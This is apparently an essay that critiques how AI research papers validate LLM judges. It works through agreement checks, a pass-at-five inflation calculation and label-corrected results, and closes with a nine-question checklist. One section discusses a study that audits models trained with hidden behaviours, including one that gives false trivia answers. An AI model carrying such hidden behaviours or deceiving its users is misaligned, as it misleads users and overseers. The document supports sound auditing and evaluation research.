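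That is a real possibility, even though the judge didn't see the names. Answers to high-status users also had a more positive tone, and a judge that gives higher helpfulness scores for a positive tone would produce the same result. The team could test this by checking whether the judge's scores exceed the human scores by a wider margin for high-status users. But the 198 answers cover nine subjects, so only about 22 would concern employment.

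The expert comparison by Artiles and colleagues covers only one of the two evaluations that rely on their judge. In the other, GPT-5.5 compared short descriptions of ideas and picked the one that was plausible but less likely to occur to researchers. The new method won 55.6% of its matches, and 72.2% when only half of each method's ideas were kept, selected using the judge's results. Nobody compared GPT-5.5's choices in this evaluation with human ones. When ten people rated ideas directly, on somewhat different criteria, the new method tied with Claude at 4.03 out of 5. The claim that the method produces a wider variety of ideas doesn't depend on the judge.

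### Recalculating the result

Kutsyk and Zieliński did the most to connect their check to their conclusions. They compared their method with an earlier one on eight models, seven of which had a hidden behaviour. Each method produced five answers to each of 100 questions about the model's behaviour, and a judge decided whether each answer described the right behaviour. A question counted as a success if at least one of its five answers was correct. The average success rate was 66% for the new method and 39% for the earlier one.

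With this rule, a judge that agrees well with human annotators on single answers could still inflate the success rate considerably. If it wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one of five bad answers 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23).

Kutsyk and Zieliński used the raters' labels to correct the results and checked whether the conclusions changed. The two methods ranked the same for all but one of the models, and for that one the change favoured the new method. This check supports the main comparison more strongly than a kappa would have.

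Other results became weaker when the raters' labels replaced the judge's. According to the judge, 59% of the earlier method's answers described a behaviour that the model didn't have, compared with 29% for the new method. The abstract says the new method "roughly halves" such errors, but with the raters' labels the reduction was only 23% to 41%.

The largest change concerned answers that describe a general tendency, such as telling lies, instead of repeating examples from the training data. Kutsyk and Zieliński use these "broad" answers to argue that their method reveals more than the data does. The raters accepted only about 30% of the answers that the judge had called broad. For a model trained to give false answers to trivia questions, the judge counted 420 broad answers out of 500. If the same 30% applied, about 126 would remain. The earlier method produced none, so the new method would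 still have an advantage.

### Questions for a validation appendix

These questions are for readers of a finished paper, whereas the formal checklists mostly cover what authors should report. The last question is the most informative because it concerns the result as well as the judge.

1. Who labelled the outputs, and did they also write the paper or the judge's instructions?
2. Did they record their own labels before seeing the judge's, and could they tell which system had produced each output?
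3. How many different outputs did they label, counting an output once however many people rated it?
4. Does the sample include every system, criterion and type of prompt behind the main results, and is there a separate figure for each?
5. Did the authors use the same labels to choose the judge or adjust its prompt? If so, how did it do on new ones?
6. Is agreement between people calculated in the same way as agreement with the judge?
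7. What would guessing score, or always giving the most common label?
8. Is the judge too strict or too lenient, and does this differ between the systems or groups that the paper compares?
9. What happens to the main result when the authors calculate it from the human labels, or use those labels to correct the judge's scores?
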